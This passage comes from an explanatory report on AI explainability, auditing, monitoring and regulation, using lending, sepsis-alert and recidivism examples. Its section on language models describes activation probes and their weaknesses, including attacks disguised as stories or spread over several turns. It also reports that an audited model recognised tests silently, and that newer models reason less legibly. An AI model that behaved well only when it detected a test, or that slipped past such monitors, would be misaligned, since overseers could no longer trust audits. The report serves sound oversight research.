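| Logic | None | 62.5 | 27.5 | 48.5 |
| Logic | AI's explanation | 89.2 | 47.5 | 72.5 |
| Logic | Expert's explanation | 68.3 | 36.2 | 55.5 |
| Logic | Probability of each answer | 55.0 | 35.0 | 47.0 |

On the puzzles, students who read a fluent explanation corrected about 13 mistakes, compared with 30 for those who saw probabilities, out of 80 chances in each group. This is weak evidence that explanations hide mistakes, because the counts are small and the differences between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). The two groups also saw answers from different AI systems, so the type of help may not have caused the difference.

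The results on the logic questions were the opposite and much clearer. Students who read the AI's explanations accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones than any other group. They were also the only group to do better than the AI alone, which was right 60% of the time. Even so, they missed more than half of its mistakes.

Other recent experiments are less encouraging. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed an AI more often when it gave explanations, but much of the increase came from cases where it was wrong, and their accuracy hardly changed. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), however, found no effect of explanations on confidence or self-reported reliance among just over 200 people.

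### When do explanations help?

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis that combined the results of 27 articles in which people chose among fixed options. On average, people who saw an AI's output with an explanation did better than people with no help, but only slightly better than people who saw the output alone, a comparison based on 7,706 participants. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so the true benefit may be smaller. The type of explanation, such as listing important inputs or showing similar examples, made no significant difference.

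A small average effect can include large positive and negative effects. The results on the logic questions suggest that an explanation is more useful when people can easily check it. A reader can compare each step of a written argument with the text of the question. On a visual puzzle, the reader has to turn the words back into shapes before checking the explanation. Cohen and colleagues offer this as one possible reason for their results, but the AI systems and the quality of the explanations also differed between the two tasks.

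Other experiments had similar results. In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested people on mazes and found that explanations reduced overreliance when they made the AI's answer much easier to check. In a 2024 experiment by Nicolas Spatola, people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot. Those who saw only its answers relied on it more than those who also saw explanations, and kept relying on it just as much after its accuracy fell.

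Checking also requires knowledge that the model lacks. Doctors recognised the asthma rule as dangerous because they knew how hospitals treat asthma patients. Someone without that knowledge could have accepted it. The apartment experiment shows that even an exact account of a model's calculation may not help, because people can follow the arithmetic without asking whether it suits the case.

Explanations can also help people decide whether to do a task themselves or delegate it to an AI. In two experiments in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, experts made predictions in their own field and could delegate any of them to an AI. Those who had first seen an explanation of how the AI generally makes predictions became better at judging their own ability. As a result, they delegated more often and made better choices about which predictions to delegate.

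## What can be recorded and measured without changing the model?

Organisations can learn a good deal about a black box through instrumentation, which means recording what the model does and measuring the results. Instrumentation includes logs, statistical checks, audits and readings of a network's internal signals. None of these alters a prediction, so a lender that starts logging its decisions loses no accuracy. Logging does require computing, storage and staff time to review the records, and it adds delay and sacrifices some privacy.

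### A record of each decision

The basic layer is a log entry for every decision. For a refused loan, it might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Application | No. 48213, 3 March 2026, 10:42 |
| Inputs | Income $41,000; debts $23,500; two late payments in the past year |
| Source of inputs | Income from a payslip; debts and payments from a credit bureau file of 28 February |
| Model | Boosted trees, version 4.2, trained on loans made from 2019 to 2024 |
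| Score | 34% chance of default |
| Threshold | Refuse above 25% (lending policy of January 2026) |
| Second model | Additive model, version 1.3: 21%, would approve |
| Who acted | Loan officer 117 reviewed the case at 14:05 and confirmed the refusal |
| Officer's reason | Both late payments were recent |

Suppose the applicant later shows that the bureau had counted one of her debts twice. The lender can run version 4.2 again with the correct figure. If the score falls to 22%, the error caused the model's recommendation to refuse, and the lender can search the log for other people whose files came from the same bureau that month. The lender must have kept version 4.2 to run this test, because a newer version might give a different score.

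The row on sources is a small example of data lineage, a record of where each input came from and how it was changed. In the intensive-care records described earlier, lineage such as a flag on each filled-in oxygen measurement would have explained the strange drop in risk at a value of 332.

A log records what happened but not why, so the table doesn't show how the trees produced 34%. Staff can change an input and run the model again, but they have to guess which one to change.

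Storing the log costs little, since a million applications at two kilobytes each take up two gigabytes. Privacy is a bigger concern, because the log holds the finances of everybody who applied, including people the lender turned away. Keeping it for longer makes it more useful to auditors but more harmful if it leaks. Sharing explanations is also risky because, according to Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI*, people can use them to infer information about a model or its training data.

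### Checking predictions against outcomes

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so that about 20% of the loans it scores at 20% end in default. Out of 500 such loans, about 100 should default, give or take 9 (one standard deviation). If 130 default, chance is an unlikely explanation and the model is probably underestimating risk, a problem that AUC can't detect.

Calibration checks are slow because a loan may take years to go bad. They are also incomplete, because the lender refuses everyone who scores above 25% and so never learns whether applicants who score 34% would have repaid. It could find out by approving a few of them at random, but then it would be changing its decisions as well as measuring repayment.

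Checks for distribution shift are faster because they need only the inputs. One measure that lenders use is the population stability index,

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ),

where eᵢ is the share of training cases in group i and aᵢ is the share of recent cases. If applicants under 30 made up 20% of the training data and make up 35% of this month's applications, the index is 0.15 × ln(0.35/0.20) − 0.15 × ln(0.65/0.80), or about 0.12. A common rule of thumb treats values below 0.1 as stable and values above 0.25 as a large shift.

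Whether the index is high or low, only outcomes can show if the predictions have become worse. In the reoffending data, risk peaked at different ages in Kentucky and Broward County. If two such places had the same mix of ages, the index for age would be zero, but a model moved from one to the other could still be wrong.

Analysts should repeat these checks for separate groups, since an average can hide a model that does badly for a minority. But some groups may have too few cases for the check to work. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested a sepsis alert at four US health systems. They compared its performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity and found no major differences beyond those explained by the groups' underlying sepsis rates. One system, MetroHealth in Cleveland, recorded nearly 104,000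 hospital visits, but only 30 of its sepsis cases were Asian patients and only seven were in the category "other", which is too few to show whether the alert works for that group.

### How many decisions should an auditor check?

Some faults appear only when a person goes through a case by hand, for example when a credit file mixes up two people with the same name. If a fault affects a share p of decisions and an auditor checks n of them at random, she should expect to find np faulty ones. The chance that she finds none is

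(1 − p)ⁿ.

If 1 decision in 500 is faulty and she checks 2,000, she should expect to find about four faulty decisions. The chance of finding none is 0.998²⁰⁰⁰, or about 2%, and it rises quickly for rarer faults.

| Fault affects one decision in | Expected in 2,000 checks | Chance of seeing none | Checks for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4 | 2% | 1,500 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 14% | 3,000 |
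| 2,000 | 1 | 37% | 6,000 |
| 5,000 | 0.4 | 67% | 15,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 82% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.02 | 98% | 300,000 |

At 15 minutes a check, 2,000 checks take 500 hours, and 30,000 take 7,500 hours, about four years of one person's work. A clean audit of 2,000 decisions shows only that the fault probably affects fewer than 1 decision in 670. A bank that makes a million decisions a year could still be making 1,500 faulty ones.

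The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every fault she sees. If she misses half of them, a fault that affects 1 in 500 decisions is as hard to find as one that affects 1 in 1,000, and the chance that she finds nothing rises from 2% to 14%.

She needs far fewer checks if she knows which group to check. Suppose a fault affects 1 decision in 5,000, but only among self-employed applicants, who make up 2% of the total. Within that group it affects 1 decision in 100, so 300 checks there give a 95% chance of finding it.

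### Running an interpretable model in parallel

One way to choose which cases a person should review is to run an interpretable model beside the black box. Both models score each case, and a person reviews it if the scores differ by more than a set amount. The black box's prediction is still the one used. Loan officer 117 reviewed the application in the table because one model predicted a 34% risk and the other 21%.

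For example, 20 of a lender's 10,000 decisions might be faulty. If the two models disagree about 600 applications and 12 of the faulty decisions are among them, reviewers who read those 600 find one fault per 50 cases, compared with one per 500 under random checks. The other eight faulty decisions are among the 9,400 cases where the models agree, so the lender still needs some random checks.

Disagreement between the two models doesn't show which is right. The black box may have used a real combination of inputs that the additive model can't represent, and a reviewer who always sides with the readable model would lose the extra accuracy. Both models can also make the same mistake. In the pneumonia project, the neural network and the readable rules would probably have agreed about asthma patients, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem. A lender that trains a parallel model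 should therefore have its staff study that model's curves as well as the cases where the two models disagree.

### The sepsis alert

Measuring a model from the outside can reveal its faults. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, released a model that predicts sepsis and alerts hospital staff. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model was a form of logistic regression, a type that people can usually read, but Epic kept it proprietary. From 2021 onwards, researchers at several health systems compared its scores with their own patients' outcomes. They found that it was poor at separating patients who developed sepsis from those who didn't, and was badly calibrated.

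Wong and colleagues suggest several reasons. One is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics usually suspect an infection already, so an alert after the order may be correct but give them no new information. Another is that Epic hadn't tested the model against clinical definitions of sepsis.

Epic released a second version in 2022, using boosted trees that each hospital can adjust to its own records. When the four health systems in the study switched to it, they kept the old model running in the background, so the researchers could compare both on the same 227,091 hospital visits. The old model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four systems, and the new one's from 0.82 to 0.92. Epic also changed the inputs, the definition of sepsis and the local adjustment, so the gain doesn't measure the advantage of boosted trees over logistic regression.

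The comparison may also slightly favour the new model because its alerts were live. A doctor who responds to an alert may order a culture and antibiotics, which count towards the study's definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues found no change in the rate of sepsis after the switch, so this effect was probably small.

A good AUC still left hospitals with many false alarms. About 41 of every 1,000 visits analyzed at the University of Michigan involved sepsis. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, the model flags about 25 of those 41, along with about 163 patients who don't have sepsis. Catching 60% of cases required a threshold score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. A hospital that copied another's threshold without measuring its performance locally could miss far more cases than it expected.

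The same model can appear more or less accurate depending on how it is measured. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version on 31,951 hospital stays. Using the usual method, which takes each patient's highest score before sepsis began, they got an AUC of 0.86. When they counted every score separately, which is closer to what staff see during a shift, the AUC was 0.62, and the share of alerts that were right fell from 14.5% to 4%.

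A monitor also detects only what someone built it to measure. The second version gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, and the study excluded patients who developed sepsis before then. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If the model detects 60% of the rest, it detects only about 42% of the hospital's sepsis cases in time, which the AUC of 0.82 does not show.

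### Probes inside language models

Language models need different tools because their outputs are text, and most of their computation never appears in it. One option is a text monitor, a second language model that reads everything the first one receives and writes. The monitor can check an answer before releasing it, but one as capable as the model it monitors could double the cost.

A probe is much cheaper. At each token, the model computes long lists of numbers in order to make its prediction, and a probe is a small classifier that takes one of these lists, x, as its input. The simplest kind computes

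score = σ(w·x + b),

where σ is an S-shaped function and training sets the weights w and the constant b from labelled examples. The model has already computed x, so the only added cost is this small sum. The operator wouldn't want to store every x. A model with 32 layers of 4,096 numbers produces about 260 megabytes of them for an answer of 1,000 tokens, at two bytes a number. It is more practical to keep only the scores.

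In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google has since put probes informed by this work into the public versions of Gemini. The table shows the error rates of two of the paper's probes and of Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a text monitor.

| Mistake (%) | Text monitor | Simple averaging probe | Improved probe |
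|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged a harmless coding request | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Missed an attack in a short prompt | 8.6 | 13.7 | 8.6 |
| Missed an attack in a very long prompt | 6.1 | 99.1 | 3.0 |
| Missed an attack spread over several turns | 13.5 | 63.3 | 26.3 |
| Missed an attack disguised as a story | 20.7 | 47.6 | 42.5 |

The simple probe fails on long prompts because it averages its score over the whole text. A harmful request of 100 tokens hardly affects the average if the other 900,000 tokens are ordinary code. The improved probe averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. Both probes were trained only on short prompts, so long prompts are a distribution shift for the monitor itself. A company that had tested the simple probe only on short prompts would have concluded that it worked fairly well.

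The improved probe matches the text monitor on short prompts at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, but it misses about twice as many attacks that are disguised or spread over several turns. Kramár and colleagues therefore suggest using the probe for clear cases and passing uncertain ones to a language model. One such combination made slightly fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the difference in errors was within the margin of error.

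A second check also helps filter out false alarms. Suppose 100 out of a million prompts are attacks. At the error rates for short prompts, the improved probe would catch about 91 of them and flag about 7,000 harmless prompts, so about 1 in 78 flagged prompts would be an attack.

According to *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (November 2026), companies haven't yet adopted probes widely. One reason is that requests for attack and for defence can look very similar. Another is that checking every token is practical only if engineers build the probe into the software that runs the model, which an outside customer usually can't do.

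### Reading an agent's next step at Barclays

Banks are interested in similar methods for AI agents, which are language models that can take actions such as placing a trade or sending a client instruction. An ordinary log records such an action only after the agent has taken it. *Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026), by two researchers at Barclays, proposes a four-step monitor that runs just before the agent acts.

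1. It takes the model's internal signals over the last 32 tokens and averages them.
2. A sparse autoencoder turns the result into a list of features, some of which have readable labels.
3. One probe uses the features to estimate whether the task calls for a tool, and another estimates whether the next action carries low, medium or high risk.
4. The bank lets the action go ahead, sends it to a person or blocks it.

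For example, if the first probe indicates that a tool is needed and the agent is about to answer without one, the bank can pause the agent.

Tatsat and Shater found that a probe on the raw signals predicted better than one on the features, but they prefer the features because an auditor can see which ones set off a warning. Explainability therefore reduces the monitor's predictive performance here, while the agent's own abilities stay the same.

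They also switched off the most important features to see whether the probe's output changed. This shows which features the monitor relies on, but they point out that it doesn't prove the same features cause the agent's action. They trained the probes on public records of agents at work and used two open models, so the results don't show how well the monitor would perform in a bank. In an October news report, *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue*, Mannix (2026) calls the system a research setup.

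Researchers can also change a network's internal signals, for instance to suppress a feature linked to bias. Tatsat and Shater (2025), in an earlier paper also titled *Beyond the Black Box*, call this "intervention" and distinguish it from observation. Because intervention alters the model's outputs, it isn't instrumentation and needs the same accuracy tests as any other change to the model.

### Translating internal activity into words

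A probe detects only what it was trained to detect. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a more open-ended method developed at Anthropic. It uses two copies of the language model. The first turns a list of internal numbers into a short text, and the second estimates the numbers from that text alone. Training rewards both copies for accurate estimates, so the text has to carry information about the numbers.

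Anthropic used the method to audit its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The translations indicated that the model sometimes represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would pass the audit and might misbehave later. The method is still a form of post-hoc explanation, and its training does not directly reward true statements, so the team confirmed the findings with other methods.

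*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability researchers have moved away from trying to explain networks completely and towards safety work that can be useful within 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable, but the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

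Lindsey also says the need is growing because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Readable reasoning was the one kind of explainability that came with better performance in language models, and companies may now have to replace some of it with readings of the models' internals, which are harder to verify. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

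### Who can act on an alarm?

Measuring a model's failures is useful only if someone is allowed to act on the results. A hospital could measure the failures of Epic's original sepsis model but couldn't repair the formula, which belonged to Epic. It could only change the threshold, silence some of the alerts or stop using the model. Four years after the first outside study found that the model performed poorly, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using it, and Wong and colleagues don't say why.

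Measurements also tend to stay with the people who build the model. Brookings describes a 2020 study of 20 organisations that used explanation methods mostly to help their own engineers find faults. The engineers may have had little reason to share what they found. Brookings argues that users shouldn't have to judge whether a model is good enough or force its owner to fix it, and that independent auditors and clearer legal liability are also needed. A borrower who is refused a loan can't see the lender's log, and even if she could, one entry wouldn't show whether the model underestimated or overestimated risk for everyone like her.

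## What limits can be set on the use of black boxes?

A governance boundary is a rule that sets where and under what conditions a model may make decisions, and when a person or another model must take over. Organisations can build such rules into their own systems, and lawmakers can impose them. Some boundaries reduce accuracy only slightly. For example, a system that uses readable rules for most cases and a black box for the rest can be about as accurate as the black box alone. The laws described below require explanations or controls, but none requires an interpretable model.

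### Limits by stakes and by score

The simplest limit is a list of approved uses. A bank might let a black box choose which customers see an advertisement, let it make recommendations but not decisions about mortgages, and keep it out of decisions to repossess a home. The bank then gives up the model's extra accuracy only in the uses it restricts.

A lender can also let a black box decide only the applications whose scores are far from the cutoff. Suppose it refuses loans when the predicted risk of default is above 25%. The model decides alone below 15% and above 35%, and loan officers decide the cases in between. If 1,500 of 10,000 applications fall in that range and each takes 20 minutes, the officers need 500 hours. Suppose also that the model is right on 95% of the other applications but only 60% of these. Officers who get 70% of them right raise overall accuracy from 89.8% to 91.3%,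 while officers who get 50% right lower it to 88.3%. Experiments on people who work with AI advice give mixed results, so the lender should measure its own officers' accuracy.

*Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (Schwartz, Berton and van Erven, 2026) traces one way to decide how wide the range should be to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 studied models that may decline to answer at a fixed cost c. If a wrong answer costs 1, the expected cost of answering is the chance of being wrong, so the model should abstain whenever that chance exceeds c. If a wrong decision costs the lender $2,000 and a review costs $200, c is 0.1, and an officer should see every case where the model has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. This assumes that the officer is always right. Later work on "learning to defer" takes the person's own mistakes into account.

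Abstention helps only if the model's probabilities are well calibrated, and it misses confident mistakes. The pneumonia network would probably have given many asthma patients a risk of death too far below any threshold for them to be referred to a doctor. A hospital therefore also needs boundaries that depend on the inputs, such as a rule that a doctor decides about every patient with asthma. An organization can also monitor its applicants and suspend automatic decisions when they start to differ sharply from those in the training data.

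### Restrictions on the model's form

Rudin describes a spectrum from models that people can follow completely to models with only light restrictions on their form. A common light restriction is monotonicity, which means raising one input can move the prediction in only one direction if the other inputs stay the same. For example, a lender might require that a higher income never raises the predicted risk. Boosted trees can guarantee this for every applicant and still be black boxes, because nobody can follow how the model reached any one score.

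The guarantee covers only the relationships someone thought to restrict. A rule that asthma may never lower the predicted risk would have blocked the most obvious form of the pneumonia pattern, but the researchers learned of that pattern from a readable model. A restriction can also be wrong. In the Kentucky records, the chance of a new offence peaked in the early to middle thirties, so forcing predicted risk to fall steadily with age would have made a court's model less accurate.

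### Sending easy cases to an interpretable model

A hybrid model combines an interpretable model with a black box and sends each case to one of them. Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, print an example trained on the Broward County records. In paraphrase, it runs:

1. For anyone aged 30 or over with no earlier crimes, predict no new offence.
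2. Otherwise, for anyone aged 24 to 30 with more than five earlier crimes, predict a new offence.
3. Otherwise, for anyone aged 30 or over with one to three earlier crimes, predict no new offence.
4. For everybody else, use a random forest's prediction.

The rules both make predictions and decide which defendants the random forest assesses, so a defendant assessed by the forest can at least see why he was sent to it, though not how it reached its prediction.

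Wang and Lin's *Hybrid Predictive Model* (2019) describes a version with a linear score and two thresholds. Cases above the upper threshold get a "yes", cases below the lower one get a "no", and the black box decides those in between. Training minimises

errors + α₁ × complexity of the linear model + α₂ × (upper threshold − lower threshold).

A larger α₂ narrows the middle band, so the linear model handles more cases. When the two thresholds meet, no cases go to the black box.

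An invented example shows why this can work. Suppose 80% of cases are easy and 20% are hard.

| Model | Right on easy cases | Right on hard cases | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable model | 90% | 65% | 85% |
| Black box | 90% | 75% | 87% |
| Hybrid | 90% | 75% | 87% |

The hybrid uses the interpretable model for the easy cases, which make up 80% of the total, and the black box for the hard ones. It is right on 90% of the easy cases and 75% of the hard ones, so its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 75% = 87%, the same as the black box's. Four people in five get a prediction they can follow.

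However, the hardest cases get the opaque predictions. Out of 1,000 people, 800 get a readable prediction, which is wrong for 80 of them. The other 200 get an opaque one, which is wrong for 50. A person with an opaque prediction is therefore two and a half times as likely to have a wrong one, and has less information with which to challenge it. An organisation could have staff review all 200, but these are the cases that are hardest to judge.

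*Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute* (2018) pointed out that a hybrid can even beat its own black box. If the interpretable model above were right on 91% of the easy cases, the hybrid would score 87.8%. This could happen because a flexible model overfits on cases that a simple rule handles well. In *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (2023), Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji proved a limit on a hybrid's error that is tightest when each part handles some of the cases. In their calculations, the best share for the interpretable part grew with the amount of data and shrank as the black box became more complex. They warn that the limit is loose and assumes that some hybrid makes no mistakes, so practitioners have to find the best share by experiment.

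### How accurate are hybrids in practice?

Schwartz and colleagues built hybrids from decision trees, in which some end points give a prediction and others pass the case to a black box. Their simplest method grows an ordinary CART tree and then looks at each end point in turn. It passes the cases there to the black box if

black box's errors + λ × number of cases < tree's errors,

where λ is the price of an opaque answer. Suppose 100 training cases reach an end point, and the tree gets 20 of them wrong and the black box 12. At λ = 0.05 the comparison is 17 against 20, so the black box takes over. At λ = 0.1 it is 22 against 20, so the tree keeps the cases. By choosing λ, an organisation states how much accuracy it will give up for a readable answer.

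They compared this method with others, including a search for the best possible tree, on 15 real data sets. The figures below are average accuracies on test cases.

| Minimum share of cases the tree handles | Best tree found by search | Converted CART tree |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 86.1% | 85.4% |
| 50% | 85.4% | 85.1% |
| 75% | 84.1% | 83.9% |

Across all their methods, raising the minimum share from 25% to 75% lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 2.1 percentage points. An organisation using a hybrid therefore still gives up some accuracy for interpretability, but it can choose how much. The experiments split numerical inputs only at their median, so a tree could separate people by whether they were older than the median age, but not by whether they were under 21. Finer splits might have reduced the loss.

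The converted CART trees did surprisingly well. Schwartz and colleagues proved that if the black box is equally accurate everywhere and the original tree is close to the best one, no other way of growing the tree can lower the error by more than 12.5 percentage points at the same coverage. On the real data, the average difference was under one point. These averages exclude three artificial problems in which, as in the earlier two-input example, no single input is informative by itself. CART does much worse than a full search on those problems.

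Their method also works on images if another model first detects concepts. On photos of 200 bird species, they trained a tree with up to eight levels on 112 concepts and let it pass difficult photos to an image network. This hybrid matched a standard concept bottleneck model while the tree handled 57% of the photos. The bottleneck model is a fairly weak baseline, since such models often perform worse than unrestricted networks.

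Engineers can train either part of a hybrid first. If they start with the black box, the rules can correct some of its mistakes. Ferry and colleagues also tried starting with the rules and then training the black box to specialise in the remaining cases, by weighting mistakes on those cases e^α times as heavily as mistakes on the others (about 7.4 times at α = 2). With one kind of black box, this setting improved accuracy on the remaining cases in 93% of experiments. The largest gain they report was 2.27 percentage points, on employment data where the rules already handled 95% of people, so the accuracy of the whole system rose by only about 0.1 points. Overall, they report that their hybrids did as well as a black box alone, and sometimes better, while giving readable answers for some of the cases.

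### Who gets the opaque answer?

In the hybrid rule list above, nobody under 24 gets a readable prediction, whatever their record. Jabbar Zare and colleagues studied how common such differences between groups are. They trained four types of hybrid on records of reoffending, income and employment, using 1,000 random resamples of the data for each setting. They kept the models with nearly the best accuracy and measured the gap between groups in the share of people who got a readable prediction. For example, if the rules cover 70% of women and 40% of men, the gap is 30 percentage points.

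In several cases the gap was close to 100 percentage points, so almost everyone in one group got a readable prediction and almost no one in another did. Gaps were usually largest when the rules handled between a quarter and three-quarters of cases, which is the range where a hybrid is most useful. With one type of hybrid trained on the Broward County records, African-American defendants generally got readable predictions less often than other defendants.

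Chance also plays a part for individuals. Jabbar Zare and colleagues measure it by

1 − 2 × |f − ½|,

where f is the share of the equally good hybrids that give a person a readable prediction. If 90% of them do, the result is 0.2. If half of them do, it is 1, and whether that person gets a reason depends entirely on which model the organisation happened to pick. These values were highest in the same middle range.

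To reduce the gap in coverage between groups, the researchers changed Ferry and colleagues' algorithm to reject any rule list with a gap of more than five points on the training data. Gaps on new cases fell sharply, while accuracy and the number of rules hardly changed. Predictions often became more equal between groups as well. The element of chance for individuals stayed about the same. However, equal coverage isn't obviously fairer in every respect. If the black box is more accurate on a group's cases, moving some of them to the rules gives those people clearer reasons but slightly worse predictions.

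### Should the law require interpretable models?

These limits all depend on an organisation choosing to adopt them. In 2019 Rudin proposed that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid a black box wherever an interpretable model performs as well. A company that sold a black box would be held accountable if someone produced an equally accurate interpretable model, and Rudin suggests treating such a sale as a form of false advertising. She proposes paying the developers of interpretable models a lump sum instead of licence fees and releasing the models to the public. She accepts that a ban applied too broadly could drive companies away from work that benefits society.

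Her weaker proposal would require an organisation that uses a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The organisation could still use the black box, but it would have to try the alternatives, and others could judge whether the extra accuracy justified using the black box.

The journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril restated the ban in 2026. In a passage that Guillaud (2026) quotes in *Interprétable plutôt qu’explicable*, he argues that lawmakers could require interpretable models at least where they perform as well as black boxes, and that the obstacle is commercial. He also criticises newer research that studies users' psychology to make black boxes inspire trust rather than make them understandable.

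Any such ban must define how close an interpretable model has to come to count as performing "as well". On the Kentucky reoffending records, where boosted trees had a slight lead, a strict ban with no tolerance would have allowed them, but a ban with a tolerance of 0.02 in AUC would have excluded them. Pretrained networks have since widened the gap on many tabular datasets, so a strict ban would now apply to fewer tasks than in 2019. The regulator also has to decide who looks for the interpretable model. A seller who wants to keep its black box has little reason to search hard, and could satisfy a loosely written reporting rule by testing one weak decision tree. The regulator could name the methods that companies must try, or publish test data and invite outsiders to compete, as FICO did.

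### When requiring simple models is inefficient

In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) use an economic model to show when it is a mistake to go further, as some people would, and require transparent models even where they predict less well. A lender chooses a prediction model, and a regulator with somewhat different aims limits the choice. The regulator can't follow a complex model and sees only a summary, a linear regression of the model's predictions on a few inputs. It can either restrict the lender to simple models that it fully understands, or allow complex models and set requirements for their summaries.

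Suppose the two disagree about the right prediction for some applicants. The regulator then does better by allowing complex models if and only if

part of the disagreement that the summary misses < part of the regulator's ideal model that a simple model misses.

Both sides are average squared errors. Suppose a lender counts a home-equity credit line as raising an applicant's chance of repayment by 10 percentage points, while a regulator worried about recessions would lower it by 10. Suppose also that 30% of applicants have such a credit line, that having one is unrelated to past defaults, and that the effects of the two add up. If the summary shows the regulator only how the model treats past defaults, it leaves out the whole 20-point disagreement, and the left side is 0.3 × 0.7 × 20² = 84. A simple model based on past defaults leaves out only the regulator's own 10-point adjustment, so the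 right side is 0.3 × 0.7 × 10² = 21, and the simple model is better for the regulator. But if the summary shows how the model treats credit lines, it captures the whole disagreement, the left side falls to zero, and allowing the complex model is better.

The regulator should therefore ask for a summary of the points on which it and the lender disagree. Post-hoc methods are usually designed to describe the model's overall behaviour instead.

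Blattner and colleagues tested this on about 300,000 US credit cards opened in 2012, with 518 inputs. The regulator in the test wanted smaller differences between ethnic minority applicants and others. The complex models were boosted trees, and both the summaries and the simple models used five inputs. The approval gap is how much more often the model would approve other applicants than minority applicants.

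| Model | Mean squared error | Approval gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, no limits | 0.0934 | 4.55 |
| Complex, limits on a general summary | 0.1025 | 0.87 |
| Complex, limits on a targeted summary | 0.1031 | 0.04 |
| Simple, chosen by the lender | 0.1103 | 1.79 |
| Simple, chosen by the regulator | 0.1142 | 1.00 |

The complex model with a targeted summary has a lower error and a smaller approval gap than either simple model. But the limits remove more than half of the complex model's lead over the lender's simple model.

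In another test, the regulator cared about predictions in a recession. The targeted limits cut the complex model's recession error from 0.178 to 0.156, compared with 0.196 for the lender's simple model. But by the lender's own measure, which gives recessions a fifth of the weight, the restricted complex model did worse than the simple one, with an error of about 0.131 compared with 0.123.

These results are a good argument against forcing lenders to use five-input linear models. They are weaker evidence against interpretable models in general, because the researchers didn't test an explainable boosting machine, which nearly matched boosted trees on other credit-card data. The regulator in their model also cares only about overall results, and so places no value on telling an applicant the reason for a refusal. The results don't contradict Rudin's ban either, because it applies only where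 an interpretable model performs equally well, and the inefficiency that Blattner and colleagues describe doesn't arise there.

### Interpretable models that stay secret

Companies object that a readable model is easy to copy. Even if a lender keeps its model private, a rival can send in many invented applications and train its own model on the answers. Brookings notes that explanations may make copying easier. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) proposes a way to explain each refusal truthfully while revealing as little as possible about the rest of the model.

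Their method works for models made of rules, where the lender refuses anyone who meets all the conditions of at least one rule. Suppose one rule is "income below $5,000". A 19-year-old who meets it could receive the explanation "income below $5,000 and aged 20 or under". The lender does refuse everyone who fits this description, but the explanation doesn't reveal that the lender also refuses older people with incomes below $5,000. If 600 past applicants had incomes below $5,000 and only 40 of them were 20 or under, a rival who sees the explanation learns how the model treats 40 people instead of 600.

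For each refusal, an algorithm adds true conditions to the explanation, up to a set number, chosen so that the explanation fits as few past applicants as possible. Finding the best choice is hard in theory, but standard software usually does it in seconds. If an earlier explanation already fits a new applicant, the lender repeats it and reveals nothing more about the model. Zhong and colleagues tested the method against three strategies for copying a model and report that it protected the model effectively. They also describe how to convert some additive models, the kind most common in financial risk scoring, into rules.

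This largely answers the trade-secret objection, because a lender's staff and its regulator could read the whole model while competitors could not. It works less well for applicants. The 19-year-old might conclude that she should reapply at 21, but the lender would still refuse her because of her low income. Zhong and colleagues would add a notice that other reasons may exist, and they point out that the lender could split its rule in two by age without changing any decision. But the added age condition had no effect on this refusal, so such an explanation can be faithful by their definition and still mislead applicants about what to change.

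### What existing rules demand

Rules in Europe and the United States differ in what they ask of an organisation that uses a black box.

| Rule | Interpretable model | Explanation | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation | No | Yes | Yes |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | No | Yes, for many decisions | Yes |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | No | Yes, for refusals | No general duty |
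| US bank guidance of 2011 | No | Not to customers | Yes |

The EU's data protection law gives people the right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing, with some exceptions. Where an exception applies, they can generally demand that a person review the decision. They can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In 2019 Rudin objected that it was unclear whether the explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model.

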